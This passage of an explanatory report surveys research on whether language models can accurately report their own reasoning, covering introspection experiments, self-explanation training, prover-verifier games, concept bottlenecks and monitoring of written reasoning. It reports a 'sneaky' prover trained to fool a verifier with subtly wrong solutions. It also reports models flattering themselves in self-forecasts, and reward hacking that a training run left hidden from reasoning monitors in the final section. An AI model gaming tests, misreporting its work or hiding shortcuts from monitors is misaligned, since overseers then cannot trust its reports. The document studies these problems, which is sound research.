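The judgment binds courts throughout the EU. It covers only decisions made by automated means, but the same court had already ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score counts as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the duty by having a bank employee sign the refusal.

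Neither law requires lenders to use a readable model. They may use a black box as long as the reasons they extract from it are true, but it is hard to check whether they are.

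## Language models asked how they weighed a decision

People can ask a language model for its reasons, but these are as hard to check as the ones lenders extract from a black box. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by training two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to make choices according to randomly chosen preferences. They then asked each model how heavily it weighed each factor and compared its answers with its choices.

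### Preferences nobody could guess

The researchers invented 100 shoppers, many named after familiar characters, and gave each one a different kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, Thor between refrigerators and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. Within each kind of choice, the two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each shopper, a program drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. It scaled each option's attributes from 0 to 1, multiplied them by their weights and chose the option with the higher total.

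Suppose Macbeth weighs only two attributes of a condo. Floor area ranges from 500 to 1,500 square feet and has a weight of 40, while ceiling height ranges from 8 to 12 feet and has a weight of −80. Condo A has 1,300 square feet and 11-foot ceilings, or 0.8 and 0.75 when each range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Condo B has 700 square feet and 9-foot ceilings, or 0.2 and 0.25.

score of A = 40 × 0.8 − 80 × 0.75 = −28

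score of B = 40 × 0.2 − 80 × 0.25 = −12

Macbeth chooses B, the smaller condo with the lower ceilings, though most people would probably prefer A.

Someone who sees only the choices can estimate the weights from them. If w₁ is the weight for area and w₂ the weight for ceiling height, the choice of B shows that 0.6w₁ + 0.5w₂ is negative. If A's ceilings were only 9.5 feet high, Macbeth would choose A, which shows that 0.6w₁ + 0.125w₂ is positive. Both can be true only if Macbeth likes space, dislikes high ceilings, and gives area between 21% and 83% as much weight as ceiling height. The true figure is 50%, and more choices would narrow the range. Logistic regression can estimate the weights of five attributes at once, even if some choices are inconsistent.

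The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each shopper, 5,000 in all, without giving them the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each shopper, from which the researchers estimated the weights it had learned. The correlation between the learned weights and the shoppers' random weights was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

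Finally, the researchers showed each model ten more pairs of options per shopper. For each pair, they told it to report how heavily it had weighed each attribute, from −100 to 100, without stating a choice. They then averaged the ten reports. They asked every question in a new conversation, so the model couldn't infer its weights from its earlier choices.

### How closely the reports matched the choices

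The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights estimated from choices.

| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| From the original models, compared with the trained models' weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| On new shoppers, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
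| On new shoppers, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models serve as a control. They had the same common sense as the trained models, but their reports were almost unrelated to the trained models' weights. This control is needed because the trained models might have kept some ordinary preferences, such as one for high ceilings, and common sense would then have been enough to guess part of their weights.

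The researchers trained the models further on correct reports for 50 of the shoppers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves. The models never saw the right answers for the shoppers they were being tested on.

The training on choices had not instilled preferences for the new shoppers, so to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean, a model had to rely on what it already assumed about him. Its reports improved here too, so the training taught more than how to repeat instilled weights. However, unlike the test with random weights, this one does not guard against the possibility that common sense shaped both the choice of cereal and the report, in which case the two could agree without any other connection.

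People don't report their own weights perfectly either. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80, though from a different experiment.

These correlations don't show directly how well a reader could use a report to predict the model's choices. A rough calculation gives an idea. If differences between the options are equally likely in every direction, two sets of weights with correlation r lead to the same choice in a share

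1 − arccos(r)/180°

of cases. This is 68% for a correlation of 0.54, 77% for 0.74 and 80% for 0.80, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The reported weights are therefore a compact theory of the model's choices, but even after training on reports, a reader would mispredict nearly one choice in four.

The theory is also very simple. The training data followed a weighted sum, and the researchers asked for exactly those weights. A model would have a harder task if it followed a rule with exceptions and had to describe that rule without being told its form. For a weighted sum, anyone who can collect enough of the model's choices can estimate the weights by regression and doesn't need the model's report. Reports would be more useful for decisions that are rare or too complicated for regression, but those reports are also the hardest to check.

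### A learned description or a look inward

Plunkett and colleagues leave open how the models produce accurate reports. Training on choices may also have taught the models to state the right weights without examining how they choose. A person could similarly learn the sentence "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" and repeat it without consulting whatever drives the choices. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a sceptical review, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) consider the experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind but agree that this question remains open.

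Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a language model whose internals researchers can inspect, in five sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. All five learned to make the choices about equally well, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. The models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights had negative correlations, so their reports tended to be the reverse of the truth. The researchers have no firm explanation for this.

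Even the largest model learned to choose according to the intended weights before it could accurately report how it chose. In one training run, the correlation between the model's choices and the intended weights was already 0.82 after 1,000 steps, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, though the model had never trained on reports.

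To find where each version stored the preferences, the researchers removed the effects of training one layer at a time. The later version stored them five or six layers earlier. This could matter because a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so preferences stored near the end may come too late for the layers that put them into words. To test this, they retrained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-weight model, whose reports had been inaccurate. Its reports became much more accurate. Retraining only later layers did not help.

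They also tested whether choices and reports depend on the same parts of the network. They trained small add-ons to each version, each for a single new shopper, and estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared these contributions using a score that is 1 if both tasks use the same parts in the same proportions. The score averaged 0.34 for the 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the 32 with inaccurate ones. They then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover a given share of the full effect.

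This is good evidence that accurate reports can share a cause with the choices they describe. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the method can't show whether a particular model's report is well founded. Among 100 shoppers in a single model, the similarity score correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.20). A replication on Google's Gemma-4 again found highly accurate reports only in the large, 31-billion-weight model, though there the reports did not lag behind the choices.

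Singh and colleagues would still not call this introspection, because they require a report to come from a representation of the model's own processing, and a stored fact about Macbeth's tastes is not one. A report can be faithful without meeting that requirement. If the same stored fact drives both the choice and the report, the report identifies a factor the model uses, whether or not the model monitors itself.

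### Training models to describe their own internals

Attribute weights summarize a model's behavior. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first published in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe what happens inside a network. The training answers came from existing interpretability methods and covered three tasks.

One task was to describe a *feature*, a direction in the network's activity that responds to particular inputs. If a feature is active at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The researchers inserted the feature into the prompt in place of a word and asked the model what it meant. For one score, a language model compared the answer with an existing description. For another, a model called a simulator used the answer to predict where the feature would be active in real text.

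Another task was to predict the effect of changing the network's activity. For example, the researchers ran the prompt "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of the activity with activity from the same prompt with "Rome" in place of "Paris". The explaining model had to predict whether the output would change and to what. In the remaining task, it had to predict how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint such as "Hint: B" were removed. For these two tasks, the researchers could compare the prediction with what happened.

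The scores in the table are out of 100. When the target is Llama-3.1-8B, the different model is Qwen3-8B, and vice versa.

| Target and task | Same model, trained to explain | Different model, trained to explain | Same model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: describe a feature, judged against an existing description | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Llama: describe its full activity at one word, scored by simulator | 49.7 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
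| Qwen: predict the effect of replaced activity | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen: predict the effect of removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Untrained models did badly on most of these tasks. Untrained Qwen predicted that a hint would make a difference only 8.6% of the time, although it did in about half the cases. When trained on its own features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, with only 0.8% of the examples.

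Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than Llama-3.1-70B did, even though the larger model has almost nine times as many weights. The larger model scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a component to translate between the two networks' activity. Two close relatives of the smaller model, Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, scored about 77, as well as the model itself. Similar internals seem to explain the advantage, and a model is most similar to itself. Singh and colleagues likewise attribute the advantage to architecture, since another model must learn to translate internal representations that the model already uses.

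The hint task needs no such translation, because the question contains only text. But a model can predict a hint's effect by working out its own answer with and without the hint. This would give it an advantage over other models without giving it any information about how it reaches an answer.

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model. Li and colleagues kept the original as the target of the explanations, so a modified copy explained the original.

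### Adapters for an unchanged model

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, avoided this problem by leaving the language model unchanged. They trained only an adapter, a small component that converts an internal direction h into a form the model can read as if it were a word in the prompt. The simplest useful version was

f(h) = αh + b,

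where α is one number and b is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Training adjusted these 4,097 numbers until the model's descriptions of known features resembled the existing labels.

The researchers scored a description by having a model write texts that fit it and checking whether the feature became active. One feature had the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet", and only 2% of the texts written from that label activated it. With an adapter, the model instead described event listeners and callback functions, pieces of code that run when something happens, such as a mouse click. All the texts written from this description activated the feature.

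On a Llama model with 70 billion weights, descriptions produced with an adapter activated the right feature 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the labels used in training. Pepper and colleagues explain that an adapter learns from thousands of labels, whose errors partly cancel, much as a fitted line can be closer to the truth than the individual points. Part of the gap comes from the test, because the adapter had six different attempts at each feature, while the labels' score came from six copies of one label. Replacing five of those copies with paraphrases raised the labels' score to 60%. The 70% score came from a somewhat larger adapter, and the simple one reached 67%.

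About 85% of the improvement during training came from b, which is the same for every feature and on its own produces only generic descriptions. Much of what the adapter learned was therefore how labels are usually worded. But h clearly also supplied content. When the direction came from a prompt about a Wikipedia topic, the model identified the right topic 94% of the time with a larger trained adapter, compared with 1% without training.

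The adapters could also reveal steps that a model never wrote down. When asked where the author of *The Republic* was born, Llama answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. Pepper and colleagues used an adapter to obtain descriptions of the network's activity on 500 questions of this kind. The unstated step appeared somewhere in the descriptions for 91% of the questions, compared with 56% without a trained adapter.

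A reader who didn't already know the right name would have trouble picking out "Plato", though. The researchers generated ten descriptions for each of 32 layers at every token, or 320 per token, and counted a success if any of them contained the right name. Even for questions where both methods succeeded, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions contained it. As with a probe, finding Plato in the network doesn't show that the network's answer depended on him.

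### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In the experiments so far, researchers gave models new preferences or trained them to describe their internals. Without such training, a model can describe its process wrongly even when its answer is right. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Researchers traced the activity inside the network and found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. A sum in the nineties that ends in 5 must be 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1.

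The school method has fidelity as a theory of Claude's answer because it gives the same result, but it isn't faithful, since Claude used a different method. Checking more sums that Claude gets right wouldn't reveal this. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations but had to develop its own internal way of doing it. The models that learned Macbeth's random preferences had no human explanation of those preferences to imitate, which may be one reason their reports were more accurate.

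Even on short prompts, the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. It therefore can't rule out that something like carrying also happens in the part it misses.

### The dispute over privileged self-knowledge

A model could describe itself accurately using only general knowledge of how language models behave. To establish that it has privileged self-knowledge, researchers must show that it describes itself more accurately than another model with the same information does. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies this standard to a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. A model that writes a wild sentence and then guesses that its temperature was high may be relying only on the sentence. The paper therefore has other models guess the temperature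 from the same prompt and sentence. Singh and colleagues cite the paper as showing that apparent introspection can fail such a comparison.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and it was more accurate than a second model trained on records of the first one's behavior. But Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

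In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Lindsey proposes a way to reconcile such results. On this view, a model has an advantage in predicting itself because it uses its own learned abstractions, but this doesn't show that it is aware of how it processes anything.

Lindsey also tested for such awareness directly, by adding a pattern of activity for a concept to a Claude model and asking whether it detected an injected thought. It sometimes did. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open models and added prompts that pushed the model towards a concept, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with sushi. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected injections fairly well when the only alternative was no injection. But they often labelled the new prompts as injections, and they still couldn't tell the two apart when "manipulated prompt"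 was an option. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's Claude model, and they conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models can't introspect.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for self-knowledge. It found that a model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations of the same answer by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. The effect also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing before they answer, so it doesn't seem to depend on a model seeing its own written reasoning. However, the comparison included no models from the same family. A close relative might have explained the answers equally well, since close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B could describe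 its features as well as it could.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied behavior that models already had before the experiment. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations. One evaluation recorded, for each academic subject, how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. The table shows the average correlation between different predictions and the model's actual behavior.

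| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's forecast about AI agents in general, from the same kind of description | 0.16 |
| The model's forecast about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
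| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general, but it made the answers more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behavior that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for other agents. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject. Three of the most advanced models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

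In some evaluations, self-knowledge would have been of little use to a model, because much the same subjects were difficult for all the models. Only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in their test scores was specific to individual models. In some evaluations of whether models follow rules while using tools, this share was as high as 97%, so self-knowledge would have been useful. But forecasting is also harder in those evaluations, because the model is shown only the start of a long task.

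These results are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues, whose models learned precise preferences from thousands of examples and then answered questions about the same narrow choices. But they show that a model's accurate reports about Macbeth's choice of condos are no reason to trust its forecast of how it would behave under pressure.

Training a model on a record of its own behavior improved its forecasts of that behavior, but the benefit didn't carry over broadly to other behaviors. The training also changed the behavior, so the retrained model was partly describing its earlier version. Plunkett and colleagues don't describe measuring the models' choices again after the training on reports, so their higher correlations might have the same problem.

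## Language models trained or built to give readable reasons

The models that learned Macbeth's preferences in condos made their choices first, then described those preferences in separate conversations. Developers can also make reasons part of every answer, either by rewarding a model for reasoning that others can check or by building a network that must base its predictions on named concepts. Either method can change the answers as well as the explanations.

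### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Language models usually solve more mathematics problems when they write out the steps, and training that rewards correct answers raises their accuracy further. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that this reward can make the written steps hard to read. They trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model began to solve each problem several ways within one solution, and later its text became largely unintelligible, though its answers were still correct.

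The researchers wanted *legible* solutions, meaning that a reader accepts the correct ones and rejects similar-looking wrong ones. They trained for this with a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, whose original training used about a thousandth as much computing power. The prover writes a solution, and the verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. A line in the prover's instructions assigns it a helpful or sneaky role. It earns a reward for correct solutions that score highly when its role is helpful, and for wrong solutions that score highly when its role is sneaky.

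In each round of training, the researchers first train the verifier on solutions to problems with known answers, so that it learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. They then keep the verifier fixed and train the prover in both roles. In the next round, the verifier's examples include the sneaky prover's earlier successes, so the same trick no longer works. Both models start each round from their original weights, and only the collection of examples changes.

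The most successful reward compares several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives four of them scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1, an average of 2. Every solution at or below the average earns −1, even a correct one. A helpful prover earns 3 for the top solution if it is correct and −3 if it is wrong, so a convincing mistake is penalized more than an unconvincing one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that with that reward the two roles quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to find mistakes.

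The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. OpenAI's research summary *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After one round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. After three rounds, it wrote that Shawna was 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the mistake.

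### What people could check, and what it cost

The verifier stood in for a person, so the researchers also tested people. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model rewarded only for correctness as on solutions from less heavily trained models. The increase was largest on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking is most useful.

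People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly after each round of the game. By the end, they did about as well as on the starting model's solutions, which resembled the human-written ones it had trained on. The game therefore left the solutions about as legible as the starting model's, while the prover's accuracy rose.

The prover-verifier game raised accuracy by about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% after the game and 80% after training for correctness alone. Together, these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems. Kirchner and colleagues call the shortfall a "legibility tax".

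The method also depends on the verifier's size. Training went much the same way when the verifier was between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by training compute. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover produced repetitive nonsense. When the two were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. The researchers hadn't tuned the settings separately for these extremes, so the limits on the verifier's size may not be exact.

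In a pilot study, ten contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as the rounds went on. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result. If the result holds, this training also produces a model that can write persuasive wrong solutions after a change of instructions, because both prover roles use the same weights.

A legible solution lets a reader check one answer but not predict the next, so it isn't a theory of the model that wrote it. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility doesn't take into account how the prover reasoned. Legibility may be enough in mathematics, where the steps are right or wrong regardless of who wrote them or why. The method is less suitable for tasks like recognizing a face, which people do easily but can't justify in words. It also needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tested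 it on only one fairly easy dataset.

### A second model to write the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write readable solutions, because their model used the same text to find the answer and to justify it. They suggested that one model could solve the problem in any way that worked and another could rewrite its working as a readable proof.

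Kim and Lee tried this with a small older model, Llama-2 with 7 billion weights. They trained a solver only to be correct, kept it fixed, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and it lost reward for making a wrong answer look convincing. A sneaky translator again gave the verifier wrong solutions. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

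| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in 2024 | 22.3% |

The translator gave the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy was almost the same as the solver's. The comparison with the single prover may exaggerate the benefit, because that prover had no space for private working before it wrote its proof. Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. The translations generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find them easier to check.

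Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution. In this report's terms, that is closer to fidelity, because the translator may reach the answer by a different route. Claude did something similar when it explained 36 + 59 by the method taught in school. A translated proof can still show that an answer is right. But this approach preserves accuracy by no longer claiming to describe how the solver found the answer, so it wouldn't help someone predict what the solver will do with an unusual problem.

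### Tasks where thinking aloud makes answers worse

Written steps help with school mathematics but not with every task. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used psychology to look for exceptions, rather than searching through large numbers of benchmarks. They chose six kinds of task on which people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. They reasoned that models might fail in similar ways if the difficulty lies in the task or in a trait that models share with people.

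Written reasoning clearly lowered the accuracy of leading models on three of the six. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* describes these as implicit statistical learning, visual recognition, and classification by patterns that have exceptions. Each has a counterpart in research on people:

- In experiments that the psychologist Arthur Reber began in the 1960s, people studied strings of letters that followed hidden rules. They could later tell which new strings followed the rules more often than chance, though they couldn't state the rules. Trying to work the rules out could make them worse at it.
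- Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a robbery in 1990. Those who then described the robber's face in words were less likely to recognize it afterwards.
- People who have to explain why things belong to a category tend to look for a general rule. If the category has exceptions, they may hold on to the rule and learn the exceptions more slowly.

The largest drop was 36.3 percentage points, between GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Other differences in how the two models were trained may account for part of the gap. On the remaining three tasks, written reasoning sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and sometimes made no difference. Liu and colleagues therefore use human failures to choose which tasks to examine, but don't assume that models think as people do.

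The three tasks with clear drops in accuracy all depend on knowledge that is hard to state as a short theory. A face has no short description that sets it apart from all similar faces, and a list of exceptions can't be shortened to a rule. The letter strings do follow rules, but these are hard to find from examples. In each case, a model that reasons in words may give too much weight to the part of its knowledge that fits into a sentence. This is only a plausible interpretation, since the drops in accuracy don't show what happened inside the models.

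Later studies of reasoning models used different tasks and also found that reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker meant, because the model could revise a literal first reading. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and on trick questions about what a phrase applies to, because the model sometimes reasoned its way from a correct first answer to a wrong one.

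*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people know or believe. Models failed more often when their reasoning was longer. This could be because they write more about hard questions, but limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the failures, which is better evidence that the length did some of the harm. The models also tended to start from the answer choices and look for a justification for one of them. They resisted misleading options better when they were made to reason first and then match their conclusion to the choices. A model that works backwards from an answer can write reasons that look sound but didn't lead to the answer.

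According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises as the reasoning gets longer, then falls past a certain point. On trivial problems, reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models for very little gain. Some keep reasoning even when told to answer directly. A developer who requires written reasoning on every task will therefore lose accuracy on some questions.

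### Predicting through named concepts

Even when written reasoning improves an answer, nothing forces the text to match the computation behind it. A *concept bottleneck* addresses this through the design of the network. One part of the network computes a score for each of a set of named concepts, and another part predicts the answer from those scores alone:

input → concept scores → prediction.

In the original form, the second step is a weighted sum. A network that identifies birds might score a photograph for "blue wings" and "yellow legs", multiply each score by a weight for each species, and choose the species with the highest total. Training requires labels for the species and the concepts in every photograph, and it penalizes errors in predicting either.

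The weighted sum is a built-in theory of the second step, much like a readable risk score for a table of data. But it is only as informative as the concept scores, which can carry hidden information, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose two species both have blue wings. The network could learn to give one a "blue wings" score of 0.91 and the other 0.97, and the second step could learn to tell them apart by the difference. A reader would see that both birds have blue wings but not why the network named them differently. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove such differences, and a large drop in accuracy afterwards would suggest that the network had relied on them.

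MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes a method by Antonio De Santis and colleagues for getting better concepts. Experts usually choose the concepts in advance, and their choices may be irrelevant or too coarse for the task. The researchers instead took concepts from a network that had already learned the task. A sparse autoencoder reduced the network's internal activity to a small number of features. A language model that can also read images then described each feature in words and marked which training images showed it. The researchers used these labels to train a bottleneck and inserted it into the original network.

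To limit leakage, the researchers allowed only five concepts per prediction, which also keeps the explanation short. But this doesn't limit how much information each score can carry. Five yes-or-no answers have 32 possible combinations, while five scores with two decimal places have about ten billion. The researchers still regard leakage as an open problem and may add further bottlenecks to reduce it.

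On tasks such as identifying birds and skin lesions, the method was more accurate than the best earlier concept bottlenecks, but De Santis says black boxes still outperform it. Its names also need checking, because the bottleneck learns from the language model's labels. If a label misdescribes a feature, the bottleneck will learn the description instead of the feature the original network used.

### A language model with 33,000 concepts

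A language model probably needs more concepts than a model that identifies birds, because it writes about many more subjects. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring hidden words and can fill in several words of a passage at once.

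No suitable list of concepts existed, so the researchers built one with a system called Atlas. It produced hundreds of millions of free-form tags for millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. The researchers trained an annotator to recognize these concepts in any passage and used it to label over a trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing. Steerling-8B learned to predict these labels along with the hidden words, so the concepts shaped the network from the start of training.

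The concepts enter at the last stage. An ordinary language model turns its internal activity into a score for every possible word. In Steerling-8B, a module first splits that activity into parts that add up exactly, so the score of a word splits in the same way:

score = named concepts + unnamed part + remainder.

The unnamed part and the remainder carry information that the 33,000 concepts don't cover. In an invented example, the model has to complete the sentence "She asked the bank for a ___". The word "loan" might get 5 points from a concept called "personal finance", 1 from other named concepts, 2 from the unnamed part and 1 from the remainder, for a total of 9. Switching off "personal finance" at this stage lowers the score to exactly 4. Users can change the model's output this way without retraining it. They can also trace an output to words in the prompt and to similar passages in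 the training data.

The breakdown is therefore faithful for the last step, which a probe or a written explanation can't guarantee. However, the named concepts account for only part of the prediction, and they explain less of it when the other two parts are larger. The concept module also makes up just 4% of the model's weights. Almost all the rest belong to a transformer that calculates how strongly each concept applies, and its calculations are as hard to follow as those of any other language model. Like the network that identified sparrows, Steerling-8B has a readable final step but no compact theory.

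### Whether readability improves with scale

Madsen and colleagues make the stronger claim that such models become easier to understand as they grow. They trained models of many sizes over a thousandfold range of computing power, using both diffusion and ordinary next-word prediction, with and without the concept module. As compute increased, the models with the module predicted the concept labels more accurately and separated the named part from the unnamed part more cleanly. A larger share of the prediction passed through concepts rather than the remainder, and the concepts' internal directions matched their names more closely.

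These are real improvements, but they don't all measure understanding. Larger models predict most things better, so they should predict concept labels better too. The rising share of concepts is an improvement only if the scores measure the concepts they are named after. A larger network might also be better at encoding other information in the 33,000 decimal scores, and this leakage would raise the share too. The match between directions and names gives some protection against leakage but doesn't rule it out. The researchers did ask people about the concepts in the library. To show that a model has become easier to understand, they would also have to test whether people can predict its output from its concepts, and whether they do so better with larger models.

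On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This shows that a model with named concepts can be useful, but not how much the concepts reduce accuracy. The other models had more training and different designs, so the gap in scores could be larger or smaller than the effect of the concepts.

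The paired models in the scaling experiment are a fairer comparison because they differ only in the module. Madsen and colleagues report that the module shifts the exponents of the scaling laws by a small, fixed amount. They conclude that the loss in performance doesn't grow with scale, but this doesn't follow from the shift alone. For example, avoidable error might be proportional to C^−0.15 without the module and C^−0.14 with it, where C is the amount of compute. If the two errors start out equal, the model with the module would have 7% more avoidable error after a thousandfold increase in compute and 15% more after a millionfold increase.

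The exponents may instead describe how fast to increase the model's size and training data, as "compute-optimal" exponents usually do. A shift in those wouldn't measure accuracy. The direct evidence would be the difference in error between paired models at each level of compute. If that difference stays constant over a thousandfold range, the claim is sound for that range, but the result is weaker evidence about models far beyond it. Laws fitted to the small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss to within 0.11, or about a 12% error in the typical probability it gives to the right word. A penalty smaller than that could easily go unnoticed in the extrapolation.

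Steerling-8B may also lose little accuracy because its predictions can bypass the named concepts. De Santis and colleagues restricted each prediction to five concepts and still saw a gap in accuracy between their networks and black boxes. Steerling-8B has thousands of concepts, plus an unnamed part and a remainder that carry whatever those concepts miss, so it loses less accuracy but explains its predictions less completely. Removing the unnamed part and the remainder and measuring accuracy again would show how much the model's predictions depend on concepts that a person can name.

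### A penalty on the account instead of the behavior

Most language models have no concept module, so developers often read a model's written reasoning to learn what it is doing. This helps them catch *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that recognizes the test cases and returns stored answers. Models often mention such shortcuts in their reasoning.

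In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

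| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem had probably grown, although someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half. If the number of hacks rose in line with the features associated with them, every 100 hacks at the start became roughly 126 by the end. Hacks that the model didn't mention then rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model's wording therefore changed much more than the number of hacks that a careful reader could have found.

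In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused more hacking, because shortcuts can become more common during training anyway. The exact percentages come from only two small runs and may not carry over to other models. Models may also differ in how easily their reasoning changes to suit a penalty. Cheng reports that Gemini models can control the content of their written reasoning better than OpenAI's can.

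The training in this run could lower the penalty by making the model either take fewer shortcuts or write about them less. Writing about them less lost no reward, whereas taking fewer would have lost the reward that shortcuts earn. This explanation does not require the model to have intended to deceive anyone.

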